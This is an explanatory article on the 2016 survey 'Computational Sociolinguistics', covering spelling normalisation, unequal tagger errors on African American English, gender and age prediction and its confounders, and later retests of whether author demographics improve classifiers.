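# "Computational Sociolinguistics: A Survey" (2016) and the case for modeling social variation in language

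## Social variation in language and the tools that ignored it, before 2016

Dong Nguyen, A. Seza Doğruöz, Carolyn Rosé and Franciska de Jong released the review article *Computational Sociolinguistics: A Survey* in 2015 and published it in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2016. It brought together two fields that had mostly developed separately. Nguyen, then at the University of Twente, later moved to Utrecht University, which credits her with an important role in establishing computational sociolinguistics as a research area.

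One of the two fields is natural language processing (NLP), which develops computer systems that analyse or produce human language, such as translation programs or tools that sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The survey calls largely the same field "computational linguistics". The other is sociolinguistics, which studies how language and society influence each other. Sociolinguists traditionally relied on interviews, surveys and long observation of a community. They wanted speech at its most casual, and their datasets were small and carefully collected.

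Their central subject is language variation, the differences in words, spelling, grammar or pronunciation between speakers or within one speaker across situations. Some people around Pittsburgh say "yinz" for "you", and they write it on Twitter too. In an example from *Sociolinguistic variation*, a Londoner may drop the /h/ in "house" and then keep it later in the same conversation. From cases like this, linguists learned that groups often differ in how frequently they use a form, not in whether they use it. To capture this, the American linguist William Labov devised the linguistic variable, a set of forms that mean the same thing but whose use correlates with some social grouping.

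A variety is a form of a language used by a particular region or group, or in a particular situation. Dialects are varieties, and so is a standard language, which usually began as the dialect of a powerful group and is not linguistically better than the others. African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans use, is a variety with its own consistent rules. A social variable is a property such as age, gender, class or region that researchers relate to language use. For example, adolescents use the most non-standard forms, because peer pressure against adult conventions is strongest at that age, while adults use the most standard language because they want others to take them seriously. These are averages, and many people write very differently from the typical member of their age group.

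### Software built on newspaper text

Most NLP tools of the period learned from examples. A part-of-speech tagger, for instance, labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. To build one, developers had people label a large body of text by hand, then fitted a statistical model to the labels. For English, the text was usually the Penn Treebank, which includes a large amount of Wall Street Journal text. Other programs, such as parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, often used the tagger's output, so a tagging mistake could cause further mistakes.

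The assumption that everyone writes alike came from newswire data. Hovy (2015) pointed out in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* that developers both trained and tested their systems on this data. Newswire writers were a fairly homogeneous group who wrote mainly to inform, so for a long time ignoring who had written a text reduced accuracy only slightly.

The journalists who wrote this text were not a cross-section of English speakers, however. In *What to do about bad language on the internet* (2013), Jacob Eisenstein noted that the Penn Treebank's news text dates from 1989, when minorities made up 7.5% of American print journalists. Women made up 37% of those journalists in 1999, the first year with a count. American Twitter users in 2012 included as many women as men, and a larger share of young adults and minorities than the American population.

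The old tools performed poorly on Twitter. The accuracy of the widely used Stanford tagger fell from 97% on the Wall Street Journal to 85% on tweets. A system for named entity recognition (picking out names of people, places and organisations) fell from 86% to 44% on the F-measure, or F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. Eisenstein also compared the texts directly by counting pairs of adjacent words. About 64% of the word pairs in a sample of tweets from June 2011 never occurred in the Penn Treebank. When he compared two random samples of tweets from the same month, 28% of the pairs in one were missing from the other.

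The evidence gave little support to two popular explanations for non-standard spelling on Twitter. The first was that writers didn't know the standard spellings, but an earlier study of text messaging had found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard vocabulary and people who did not. The second was that writers shortened words to fit Twitter's 140-character limit, in which case the short forms should appear mostly in messages close to the limit. In a million tweets, however, Eisenstein found that messages containing "bout" averaged 75 characters, while those containing "about" averaged 89. Other possible causes include the keyboard on the writer's phone and the writer's wish to come across as a particular kind of person.

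### Normalisation and what it removes

The usual response was normalisation, which means rewriting non-standard text in standard spelling before a system processes it. For example, the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal once tweeted "dats why pluto is pluto". A tagger trained on news is much more likely to tag this correctly if the first word is changed to "that's". By 2013 researchers had used normalisation to improve tagging, parsing and machine translation. The main alternative, domain adaptation, adjusted the tools to suit tweets instead of changing the text.

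Eisenstein had worked on both approaches but objected to their assumptions about language. Normalisation requires a norm, and it is often unclear which one to use. For example, "flvr" could become "flavor" or "flavour". One hand-labelled dataset corrected "ain" only as far as "ain't", which would rarely appear in the Wall Street Journal outside a quotation.

Rewriting text in standard spelling can also change its meaning. Eisenstein's example is a tweet by the comedian Sarah Silverman, "ya ur website suxx bro". If "bro" becomes "brother", a reader may wonder whether Silverman is addressing a relative or a monk. The joke also depends on imitating the type of person who ends sentences with "bro", and standard spelling removes that imitation.

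Eisenstein objected partly on political grounds, arguing that software that works best on standard forms supports those forms against the ones that less powerful groups prefer. Adapting tools to Twitter does not solve this, because Twitter contains many styles of writing, and a tool tuned to the typical tweet will still fail on others. Eisenstein also predicted that any fixed tool would get worse as online language changed. The evidence for this prediction was weaker. When two samples of tweets were one month apart, 24.4% of the word pairs in one did not appear in the other, and the figure never rose above 25.2%, even at gaps of about two years.

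Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the loss of meaning with the spelling "cooooll". A normaliser changes it to "cool", but the extra letters carry information. Brody and Diakopoulos (2011) had shown this in *Cooooooooooooooollllllllllllll!!!!!!!!!!!!!!*, using half a million tweets from a single day in March 2011. They collapsed every run of a repeated letter, so that "nice", "niiice" and "niccccceee" fell into one group, and took the most common spelling in each group as the normal one. Lengthened words appeared in 17% of the tweets despite the character limit, and "nice" alone had 76 spellings.

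Brody and Diakopoulos then checked the words against an existing list of subjective words, which express opinion or feeling. Words on the list had an average of 2.41 different spellings, compared with 1.79 for other words. The comparison did not adjust for word frequency, and common words have more chances to be lengthened, so the true difference may be smaller or larger. Still, it is plausible that, as they suggest, repeated letters represent the drawn-out sound or change of pitch that speakers use to stress a word. Younger people also lengthen words more than older people, so the spelling is a clue to the writer's age as well as mood.

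Researchers who work on historical texts face the same problem, since old spelling varies too. Some normalise the text so that their tools can process it, then restore the original spellings. Lengthened words such as "loooove" remain difficult for newer tools, and *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examines them as a challenge for current language models.

### Unequal errors

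An accuracy of 85% on Twitter is an average over everyone who tweets. In 2015, researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested whether the tools made more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'.

In *Tagging performance correlates with author age* (2015), Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard compared how well part-of-speech taggers handled English and German text by authors of different ages. Controlling for gender and region, they found that the taggers did better on text by older authors. They linked this to the training data, which came from a demographically skewed sample of writers.

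A second experiment concerned AAE. In *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) wanted to test claims from sociolinguistics on far more people than interviews can reach. (The reference atlas of North American English covers only 762 speakers.) They chose 25 pairs of spellings in which one reflects an AAE pronunciation, such as "brotha" and "brother", "skreet" and "street" or "mouf" and "mouth", and collected 79,396 tweets that contained them. Studying grammar as well as spelling would require a reliable tagger, so they tested three on sentences labeled by a professional annotator, 100 with AAE features and 100 without.

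| Tagger | Designed for | Accuracy with AAE features | Accuracy without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | News text | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 |
| GATE | Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| ARK | Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 |

The Stanford tagger mislabelled more than a third of the words in the AAE sentences and about a quarter of those in the others. "Brotha" was variously tagged as an adverb, a verb or a foreign word. The taggers often labelled "finna" (from "fixing to", meaning "going to") as a particle, where the annotator had marked it as a verb.

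ARK's result suggests that the gap depends a good deal on how developers build a tagger, and that AAE is not inherently hard to tag. But although ARK was almost equally accurate on both sets of sentences, it was less accurate than GATE on each, so it was not the best tool available to AAE writers.

The test was small, with 200 sentences and one annotator. The researchers also selected sentences by spelling, without knowing who had written them, and people sometimes quote AAE forms or joke about them. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated that about one in 20 uses of "bafroom" on Twitter was a quotation or joke. The figures therefore measure errors on a way of writing, and only indirectly measure errors on text written by a particular group of people.

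### The first gains from speaker information

In *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013) tested whether sentiment analysis tools make fewer mistakes when they take the writer's gender into account. They split the task into deciding whether a tweet expresses an opinion or feeling and deciding whether that sentiment is positive or negative. They had noticed that the same word can be positive or negative depending on who writes it. For example, women on Twitter were more likely to use "weakness" positively ("Chocolate is my weakness!") and men to use it negatively.

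The researchers took 800,000 tweets each in English, Spanish and Russian, written by users whose gender they knew or could infer from names. They built lists of sentiment words and estimated, separately for men and women, how often each word appeared alongside positive or negative terms. They then fed counts of these gender-dependent words into a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, and tested it on 2,000 tweets per language that crowd workers had labelled for sentiment.

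A classifier that used the author's gender had a higher F-measure in telling positive from negative than one that ignored it, by 2.5% for English, 2% for Spanish and 1.5% for Russian. In telling opinion from neutral statement, the gains were 5%, 0.5% and 1%. These gains are relative, so the 5% is a rise from 0.60 to 0.63. That rise came with logistic regression, the weaker of two methods on this task. The other method, a support vector machine, scored 0.68 for detecting opinions in English with or without gender, so switching methods improved the score more than adding gender did.

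The effect was small but seems to have been real. When Volkova and colleagues shuffled the male and female words at random, accuracy dropped, so the improvement did not come just from giving the classifier more features. Adding a label for the author's gender without the word lists brought no significant improvement. They also tried counting repeated letters, as in "nooo", but this made performance worse. The link Brody and Diakopoulos had found between lengthening and sentiment was evidently not easy to exploit.

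Hovy extended the idea to age, to three tasks and to reviews from five countries (Denmark, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) on the consumer website Trustpilot. The method used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (100 in this case). A program learns these numbers from the words that tend to occur nearby, so words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Hovy trained separate embeddings on reviews by men, by women, by people under 35 and by people over 45, and on mixed sets of the same size for comparison. Each group's classifier used that group's embeddings and training examples to identify a review's sentiment, its topic, or its author's age group or gender (whichever of the two the system did not already have).

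Adding speaker information raised F1 scores, averaged over the five countries, by 0.04 to 0.55 points on a 100-point scale. The largest gain came from using age in sentiment analysis (55.89 to 56.44), and the smallest from using age in topic classification (53.22 to 53.26). Hovy called the improvements small but consistent, which overstates their consistency. Speaker information produced a statistically significant gain in 8 of the 30 comparisons. In 7 others, the system without it scored higher, and one of those differences, for German topic classification using age, was also significant.

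Hovy kept the classifiers simple to isolate the effect of age and gender, and thought that more sophisticated ones could gain more. The English results with the support vector machine suggested the opposite, and later researchers would retest the claim on newer models. The method was also difficult to apply in practice because it requires each author's demographic group. Among Trustpilot's British users, Hovy had a gender for 62%, some guessed from first names, and an age for only 7%.

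## What the 2016 survey argued

The survey first appeared as a preprint in August 2015. Nguyen and colleagues revised it in April 2016, and the journal published the 57-page article that September. Nguyen and colleagues had proposed the article for computational linguists interested in sociolinguistics. In the finished version they also addressed sociolinguists, who could use computational methods to study far more text than they could read.

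Most of the article reviews other people's research. One part covers language and identity, mainly gender, age and region. Another covers how people adjust their language to each other in conversations and online communities, and a third covers people who use more than one language. Nguyen and colleagues framed the review with an argument about what computational linguists had been leaving out.

### The argument

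"Computational Sociolinguistics: A Survey" starts from the view that language has a social side, which computational linguists had neglected while concentrating on the information it conveys. "The train is late" and "trains late lol" state the same thing about the world, but they suggest different writers, or one writer addressing different people.

The social side of language has patterns that researchers can measure. For instance, some Americans say "might could". A researcher used Twitter to map such forms at a fraction of the cost of traditional dialect studies, and the results closely matched the maps from those studies.

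The patterns are group averages and do not determine how any one person writes, because people have what the survey calls speaker agency, the freedom to choose language that presents them in a certain way. A teenager can write like an adult to impress an employer, and an adult can write like a teenager as a joke. Agency has limits (a heavy smoker may be unable to produce a smooth voice), and social expectations influence everyone.

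It follows that software should not erase variation, as normalisation does, because variation carries information. Software also should not infer a person's identity directly from that variation, because many people differ from the average for their group. "Signal rather than noise" is a fair paraphrase of this view of variation, but not the survey's wording.

### Gender as a fixed category

Much of the research covered in the survey used programs to guess whether a man or a woman had written a text. Nguyen and colleagues objected that this treats gender as a trait, whereas many sociolinguists, following the philosopher Judith Butler, see it as something people do, partly through language.

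An online game gave some evidence of how often people's tweets suggest the wrong gender to readers. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) asked players to guess a Dutch Twitter user's gender and age from 20 to 40 of the user's tweets. Annotators had already worked out the correct answers for 200 users from their profiles and other public pages. The game produced almost 42,000 usable guesses, about 210 per user. The majority guessed the wrong gender for 16% of the users. Both the majority and an automatic classifier were wrong for 10.5%.

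One of these tweeters wrote "loveyou" and used typed hearts, and 77% of 181 players thought the writer was female. He was a 16-year-old boy who talked mostly with female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. In other cases the players were unsure. A 40-year-old woman joked that she had fallen flat on her face and so had the Dutch cabinet, and 46% of players guessed her gender correctly.

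The researchers concluded that more than a tenth of the users did not write in the way the players associated with their sex. Some of the errors may instead be due to a lack of evidence, since a few dozen tweets may contain little information about gender. The guesses also depend on the players' stereotypes about how Dutch men and women write, which may be wrong. In this paper, the phrase "a signal rather than noise" refers to disagreement between the people who label data.

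*Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) offered stronger evidence that did not rely on anyone's impressions. The researchers analysed 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 Americans, whose gender they inferred from first names. They first predicted each writer's gender, as such studies usually do, and their program was 88% accurate using only the 10,000 most common words and symbols.

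They then set gender aside and had a program group the writers by the words they used. Of the 17 groups large enough to report, 14 were at least 60% male or 60% female, so word choice was clearly related to gender. Emoticons and abbreviations such as "omg" made up 4.28% of what women wrote and 2.99% of what men wrote, but some groups reversed this pattern. The figure was only 1.84% in one group that was 63% women, and 5.95% in another that was 74% men and used several features of AAE. A program that had learned to associate these terms with women would tend to misclassify writers in both groups.

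People whose language was less typical of their gender also tended to have fewer contacts of the same gender. Bamman and colleagues looked at whom each person regularly exchanged messages with. Among the tenth of women whose language the program rated most typically female, 77% of contacts were women on average, compared with 40% among the least typical tenth. Men showed a similar pattern, with 78% male contacts in the most typical tenth and 49% in the least typical. The program's mistakes were therefore not random. The study does not establish why, since people may adapt to their friends or may choose friends who already share their interests and style. The researchers criticised the division into two genders, but their labels still depended on it.

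### Age and dialect

The survey makes a similar criticism of how researchers treated age. Most programs predicted a writer's chronological age, but two 25-year-olds can lead very different lives if one is a student and the other has a job and children. Researchers also set the boundaries between age groups at different ages (18, 20, 30 or 40, for example), which made their results hard to compare.

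Older people's ages are especially hard to guess. Players in the Dutch game consistently underestimated older users' ages, and the error grew with age. This is probably because people in mid-career mostly use standard language, so their writing differs less from one age to the next.

Another problem is that most datasets come from a single period. Suppose young Twitter users type more smileys than older ones. The young users may give up smileys as they get older, or their generation may keep using them for life. The data look the same in both cases, but in the second case a program that associates smileys with youth will become less accurate every year.

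Dialects are hard to separate from one another. The survey uses an example from dialect research, in which a traveller goes from village to village. People in neighbouring villages understand each other easily and people in distant ones may not, but the traveller never reaches a point where one dialect stops and the next begins. Which varieties count as languages often depends on politics. The labels used to train programs can also be unreliable. When crowd workers identified the dialects of Arabic texts, many chose their own dialect too often.

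### Accurate predictions for the wrong reason

A program can predict gender well without having learned anything about gender. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this as a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a study captures what it is meant to capture while controlling for other influences. In their archery analogy, a method is reliable if the arrows land close together, but valid only if they land around the centre of the target. Computational linguists were good at checking whether their results were reproducible and their predictions accurate, but they seldom asked whether they had measured the right thing.

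An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a dataset contains blogs by 100 engineers, most of them men, and 100 teachers, most of them women. The word "server" is used by 70% of the engineers and 10% of the teachers, and within each profession men and women are equally likely to use it.

| Invented data | Men | Men who use "server" | Women | Women who use "server" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
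| Engineers | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Teachers | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 100 | 22 |

A program that uses only the totals will associate "server" with men. If it guesses "man" whenever the word appears and "woman" otherwise, it will be right about 58 men and 78 women, an accuracy of 68%. But on a group of 50 male and 50 female engineers, its accuracy will be 50%, no better than chance. The word indicated a person's job, and job was what statisticians call a confounder because it happened to correlate with gender in the first dataset.

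Something similar seems to happen with real blogs. In *Modeling of Stylistic Variation in Social Media with Stretchy Patterns*, Gianfortoni, Adamson and Rosé (2011) used blogs by people in ten occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. After training on 3,000 blogs, a program that used single words predicted gender with 49.5% accuracy, no better than chance. The researchers also trained programs on nine occupations and tested them on the tenth. Programs that used single words then averaged 51% accuracy, compared with 61% when the same occupations appeared in training and testing.

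"Stretchy patterns", which are sequences of word types with gaps between them, worked better. One pattern is a first-person pronoun, then up to six other words, then a third-person pronoun, as in "i have time for them". These patterns reached 59% in the first experiment and 54% on unfamiliar occupations, although in six of the ten occupations they were within two points of chance.

Single words did no better than chance in the first experiment but reached 61% in the second when the occupations were mixed. These results are hard to reconcile because both datasets balanced gender within each occupation. The safest reading is that word cues transfer poorly from one occupation to another. The results don't justify concluding that men and women in the same job write alike.

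The type of text can also confound the results. Bamman and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Herring and Paolillo, who found that women more often wrote diary blogs and men more often wrote blogs linking to outside material. Within each type, the expected gender differences in word use disappeared. The survey notes that this study was fairly small. It also cites programs that predicted gender better than chance on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. So some of the difference between men's and women's writing probably remains after accounting for genre and topic, but less than the headline accuracies suggest.

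### How one person's language changes

The same person also speaks differently in different situations. In a classic study from New Zealand, the sociolinguist Allan Bell found that newsreaders changed their style depending on the radio station, even when they read the same news on the same day. People also tend to speak more like the person they are talking to, which psychologists call accommodation.

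This is difficult to measure, because friends may write alike without influencing each other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, dealt with the problem by comparing a person's replies with other replies by the same person to the same partner:

*accommodation = P(reply has the feature, given that the message had it) − P(reply has the feature)*

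Here P stands for probability. In another invented example, Ben uses a word such as "maybe" or "perhaps" in 30% of all his replies to Ana. When Ana's message contains such a word, he does so in 36% of his replies. His accommodation to Ana on this feature is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. If Ben and Ana merely had similar habits, both probabilities would be 0.30 and the result would be zero. Ana's accommodation to Ben is calculated separately, since one partner may adapt more than the other.

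The researchers applied the measure to 215,000 Twitter conversations between 2,200 pairs of users. They chose 14 types of words that reveal little about the topic, such as articles, prepositions and negations. For 13 of the 14, average accommodation was above zero and statistically significant. The exception was "you" and related words, perhaps because "you" refers to a different person when the other partner says it.

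Earlier theory suggested that people of lower status adapt more to people of higher status. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found almost no sign of this on Twitter, where they had to judge status from rough indicators such as follower counts. According to the survey, later work found the effect in Wikipedia discussions and US Supreme Court arguments, where status is clearer.

The measure does not rule out every other explanation. Ben and Ana may discuss weekend plans on some days and football on others, and both say "maybe" more when discussing plans. The formula would count this as accommodation even if neither was adapting to the other. Restricting the analysis to words not tied to a topic reduces the problem but does not solve it.

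### Texts in more than one language

Many people switch languages within a conversation or even a sentence, but most NLP tools assume that each text is in one language. Programs that identify the language of a whole document do poorly when they have to label each word. In a study of English and Hindi on Facebook, the main obstacles to part-of-speech tagging were identifying the language of each word and converting Hindi written in Roman letters to its usual script.

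The choice of language can carry social meaning too. Some Twitter users in the Netherlands wrote in both Dutch and a minority language, Frisian or Limburgish. They mostly used Dutch, especially in tweets for a large audience, but often switched to the minority language in conversation. A system that translated everything into Dutch before analysing it would lose this distinction.

### The research agenda

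Nguyen and colleagues ended the survey by recommending more research on grammar and pronunciation, since most studies had counted words. They also recommended more work on languages other than English, on video and audio recordings, and on social class, which few researchers had examined because people rarely state their class in an online profile.

Nguyen and colleagues asked researchers to control for several social variables at once and to test their models on more than one kind of text. They also wanted models that people can interpret. Social scientists usually work with models that have fewer than 100 parameters, and often fewer than ten, while models in computational linguistics commonly had tens of thousands. Nguyen and colleagues accepted that simpler models might predict less accurately, but the survey gives a company that only needs good predictions little reason to accept lower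 accuracy.

### Guessing who the writer is

The survey warns that gender and age are not fixed categories and that programs misclassify people who depart from the average, but it also presents automatic detection of these traits as useful for tools that analyse trends. It suggests that researchers could use predicted traits to control for confounders when they don't know the actual ones. It cites the early accuracy gains from speaker information as a further reason to take identity into account.

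Using predicted labels as controls risks circular reasoning. Suppose a program labels writers as men or women by their use of typically male and female words. It will label many men who write in a typically female way as women, and many women who write in a typically male way as men. A researcher who then compares the language of the two groups will overestimate how much men and women differ, because the program used that language to sort them.

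The alternatives also have drawbacks. People's own statements are more trustworthy, but in one study only 0.75% of Twitter users gave their age. Census figures describe the area where someone lives, which may be a poor guide to the individual. Researchers can also group people by how they write, as Bamman and colleagues did, without assigning them a gender. Predicted labels may still be good enough for estimates about large groups if researchers know how often and for whom the labels are wrong. Using them to decide how to treat a particular person is much harder to defend. The survey does not distinguish between these two uses.

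The survey also contains little about fairness. Nguyen and colleagues point out that social media users are not representative of the population, and that the way researchers select tweets can add further bias. For example, tweets with location data come disproportionately from women and younger people. They briefly discuss privacy. In the agenda, they mention the taggers' unequal errors and call for tools that are "not biased towards certain social groups" because sociolinguists need such tools for their research. They do not discuss how the errors might harm the people whose language the software processes incorrectly, and propose no test for deciding when a tool is good enough. Nguyen (2017) later included biases in data and ethical challenges in the outline of a tutorial on the field.

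## How the survey was taken up and its accuracy claim retested

Several later papers cite the survey as an introduction to its field. Hovy and Yang (2021), in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, refer to it for an overview of a closely related issue. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025), in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, cite it as part of a field that they still call emerging, nine years after the survey appeared. Nguyen also cites it in later papers, once to support the criticism that NLP research on variation had mainly dealt with broad categories such as nation, sex and age.

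### More social factors than age and gender

Hovy and Yang made much the same argument as the survey but applied it to more than the speaker. They compared NLP with economics before the 1970s, when economists assumed that people always acted rationally. In their view, NLP researchers made a similar simplification by assuming that language only conveys information. They listed seven social factors that this assumption leaves out: the speaker, the receiver, the relation between the two, the context, social norms, culture and ideology, and the speaker's goals. Age and gender, the main subjects of earlier research, are both attributes of the speaker.

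The other factors matter because the same words can serve different purposes. A slur may be an insult from a stranger and a joke between close friends, so a hate speech detector that uses only the words will misclassify some cases. "Take your time, I love waiting for you" is so obviously untrue that a listener takes it as sarcasm.

Hovy and Yang wrote that systems with even a minimum of social factors already showed "remarkable improvements". Their evidence about speakers included experiments by Volkova and colleagues and by Hovy, but those gains were too small to be called remarkable. They had a better example for social relations, a 2020 study in which information about users' friendships improved hate speech detection by up to 5%. In 2025, *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, by Yang, Hovy and two colleagues, reported "relatively limited progress" in making models aware of social factors,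 even though the models had become much better at language itself.

### From the writer's group to social meaning

Nguyen revised the case differently in *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, a 2021 paper with Rosseel and Grieve. It introduced NLP researchers to social meaning, which is what a linguistic form suggests about its user beyond the literal content. For example, "left the diapers in the trunk" and "left the nappies in the boot" describe the same action, but the first sounds American and the second British.

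Social meanings can be very local. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off the northeast coast of the United States, Labov found that fishermen who opposed the growth of tourism had a distinctive pronunciation of the vowels in "right" and "house". Islanders who felt closer to the mainland used a more standard American pronunciation. A dataset that recorded only age, gender and nationality would not capture this difference.

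Social meanings also depend on what the listener believes about the speaker. In experiments on American English, "coming" made a speaker sound knowledgeable to listeners who thought they were hearing a professor. When the experimenters introduced the same speaker as an experienced professional, "comin" had that effect.

The survey had already stressed speaker agency, but it had also cited the accuracy gained by using authors' gender as a reason to model identity. Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve preferred to let social meanings emerge from how people use language rather than assign people fixed attributes. On this view, labeling a writer as a 40-year-old woman leaves out most of the information a program needs, because she may write "doin" to a friend and "doing" to her employer.

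They therefore recommended that software represent "doin" and "doing" differently when the difference matters to the task. Some researchers were training models to represent such variants identically, so that the models would cope better with typing errors. This has the same drawback as normalisation, because the model loses the information in the original spelling even though the text keeps it.

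The proposal was hard to put into practice because no datasets existed for testing whether a model had learned social meanings, and sociolinguists knew much more about the social meaning of pronunciation than of spelling. The three researchers expected a full solution to take years.

### What word embeddings retain about spelling

A year earlier, Nguyen and Grieve (2020), in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, had tested whether existing methods picked up some of this information. They trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, on 14.1 million tweets from the London area and 269 million Reddit posts. They then compared 794 pairs of spellings, covering seven types of variation. Some variants were probably deliberate, such as lengthened words ("andddddd"), dropped g's ("goin") and omitted vowels ("grl"). Others were probably mistakes, such as swapped letters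 ("myslef"), slips to a neighbouring key ("intetesting") and common misspellings ("existance"). The remaining type was British versus American spelling.

The most informative results come from skipgram, a method that ignores spelling and learns only from the surrounding words. Before training, it treats "goin" and "going" as no more related than "goin" and "table", so any pattern it finds must come from differences in how people use the words.

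In the first test, the researchers took the numbers representing "cooking", subtracted those for "cookin", added those for "movin" and checked whether the closest word was "moving". On Reddit, this method found the right word for 38% of the dropped g's, compared with 10% when the program simply chose the word closest to the spelling without the g. For lengthened words, the figures were 8% and 2%. On Twitter, the method did better than the simpler one for only three of the seven types of spelling variation.

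Nguyen and Grieve next measured how similar the two spellings in each pair were, on a scale where random pairs of words averaged 0.12 and identical words would score 1. Lengthened words averaged 0.46, and dropped g's and omitted vowels 0.48. Swapped letters averaged 0.66, common misspellings 0.71 and British and American spellings 0.72. Deliberate variants were less similar to the conventional spelling than mistakes were. Nguyen and Grieve suggested that people use deliberate variants in particular situations, whereas a typing error can happen anywhere. This is plausible, but they judged intention from the type of spelling and had no direct evidence of what the writers meant.

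In the last test, a classifier had to identify the type of variation from the difference between the two embeddings. Dropped g's, for example, occur mostly in verbs, so a classifier could do well just by recognising verbs. To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers compared it with a control that was given only the conventional word and how common the variant was. On Reddit, the skipgram classifier had an F1 of 0.87 and the control 0.72. On Twitter, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, so the "clear performance improvement" that the paper reports is true of Reddit but barely of skipgram on Twitter. This may be because the London Twitter dataset was far smaller.

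As in earlier research, younger people lengthened words more. Of the sampled Twitter users who did so, an estimated 17% were 18 or younger, compared with 10% of those who used the ordinary spellings. The program that estimated ages used details such as profile pictures and user names but not the tweets, so the spellings could not influence its estimates. The tests show that embeddings can separate some variants by use, which a model would need to do before it could learn their social meaning. They did not measure what the spellings suggested to readers.

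### Language models as models of varieties

By 2025 the discussion had moved on to large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Nguyen argued in *Collaborative Growth* (2025) that sociolinguists could use these models in their research and had a crucial role in developing them.

Grieve and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this. They argued that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which one. They define a variety as a population of texts defined by up to three things: the social background of the people who produced them, the situation in which they did so, and the period. Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are a variety, and so is the whole of English. A model's training text is a sample from such a population, and possibly a poor one. Developers often describe their training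 text only in terms such as "a broad swath of internet data".

A model trained on texts models a variety almost by definition if any set of texts with something in common counts as a variety. The claim is useful mainly for the practical question it raises. Developers who want a model to serve speakers of Scottish English or AAE can ask what share of the training text comes from those speakers, and in which situations they produced it. A large amount of AAE from Twitter, for instance, may reveal little about how its speakers write to a doctor. Grieve and colleagues recommend choosing training text with such differences in mind. They present this as a perspective to guide later experiments and do not offer specific solutions.

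### The accuracy gains with newer models

The survey also claimed that NLP tools are more accurate when they take account of who wrote a text, and this was easier to test. The early gains in accuracy were in simple classifiers. Huang and Paul (2019) then found in *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification* that a neural network classified English social media posts more accurately when it adapted to the writers' gender, age, country and region.

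In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher, Hovy and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with BERT, a language model trained on a large body of general text before it is trained for a specific task. They used the same Trustpilot reviews as Hovy's 2015 experiment.

The researchers first gave the model extra training on reviews. They hid 15% of the words and had the model fill them in while also predicting whether the author was a man or a woman, or under 35 or over 45. If men and women write differently, predicting the author's gender should teach the model how. The researchers then trained the model to identify each review's sentiment or topic. For the topic task, they used equal numbers of reviews from each group on each topic, so that the model could not benefit from women reviewing more clothing shops.

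The main control was a model that had extra training on the same reviews, but only to predict hidden words. Any advantage over this control should come from the information about authors, since both models had seen the same number of reviews. The researchers ran the comparison with a BERT trained on 104 languages and again with separate BERTs for English, German, French and Danish. The second run was needed because the multilingual model might improve simply by getting better at those four languages.

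The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five countries. The last column is for the version that predicted the author's group from the hidden words. A version that predicted the group from the whole review scored within 0.6 points of this one in every row.

| Model | Task | Author trait | No extra training | Reviews only | Reviews and author trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Sentiment | Gender | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
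| Multilingual | Topic | Gender | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Multilingual | Sentiment | Age | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Multilingual | Topic | Age | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| One language | Sentiment | Gender | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| One language | Topic | Gender | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| One language | Sentiment | Age | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| One language | Topic | Age | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |

The models with author information did better than models with no extra training in all eight comparisons. Against the control, they did better in four, worse in three and the same in one, with an average difference of about zero, so most of the apparent benefit came from training on more reviews.

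Another experiment used social media posts (for gender) and blogs (for age) instead of reviews in the extra training, then tested the multilingual model on British and American reviews. Knowledge of how men and women write should be useful whatever kind of text it comes from. With author gender included, the sentiment score was on average 1.0 point lower than after training on reviews, which removed more than half of the original gain. The control's score fell by 0.8 points.

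Hung and colleagues were not entirely consistent about the result. After a statistical analysis of all their experiments, they wrote that training with gender generally helped and training with age did not, but in their conclusion they called the effect of demographic information negligible. The table is consistent with a small benefit from gender in sentiment analysis, of about half a point. In the one-language models, the advantages over the control were not statistically significant.

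Hovy had kept the amount of text equal, so the 2015 gains were not also just a result of training on more reviews. His largest average gain was about the same as the largest advantage in the table. His system was given each author's group along with the review, while the BERT models only learned beforehand to predict it. The retest does not support Hovy's expectation that more sophisticated models would gain more, nor does it show that the original differences were spurious. It covered only two traits, five Western countries and models far smaller than today's chatbots.

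### Information about the people who label text

Demographic information can also describe the people who label the text. If two people disagree about whether a comment is hateful, any explanation has to involve them, since the comment's author is the same. Cai and Zafarani (2026) studied demographic information about labelers in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*. Their results do not test the survey's claim about authors, but they may explain why demographic information only sometimes helps a classifier.

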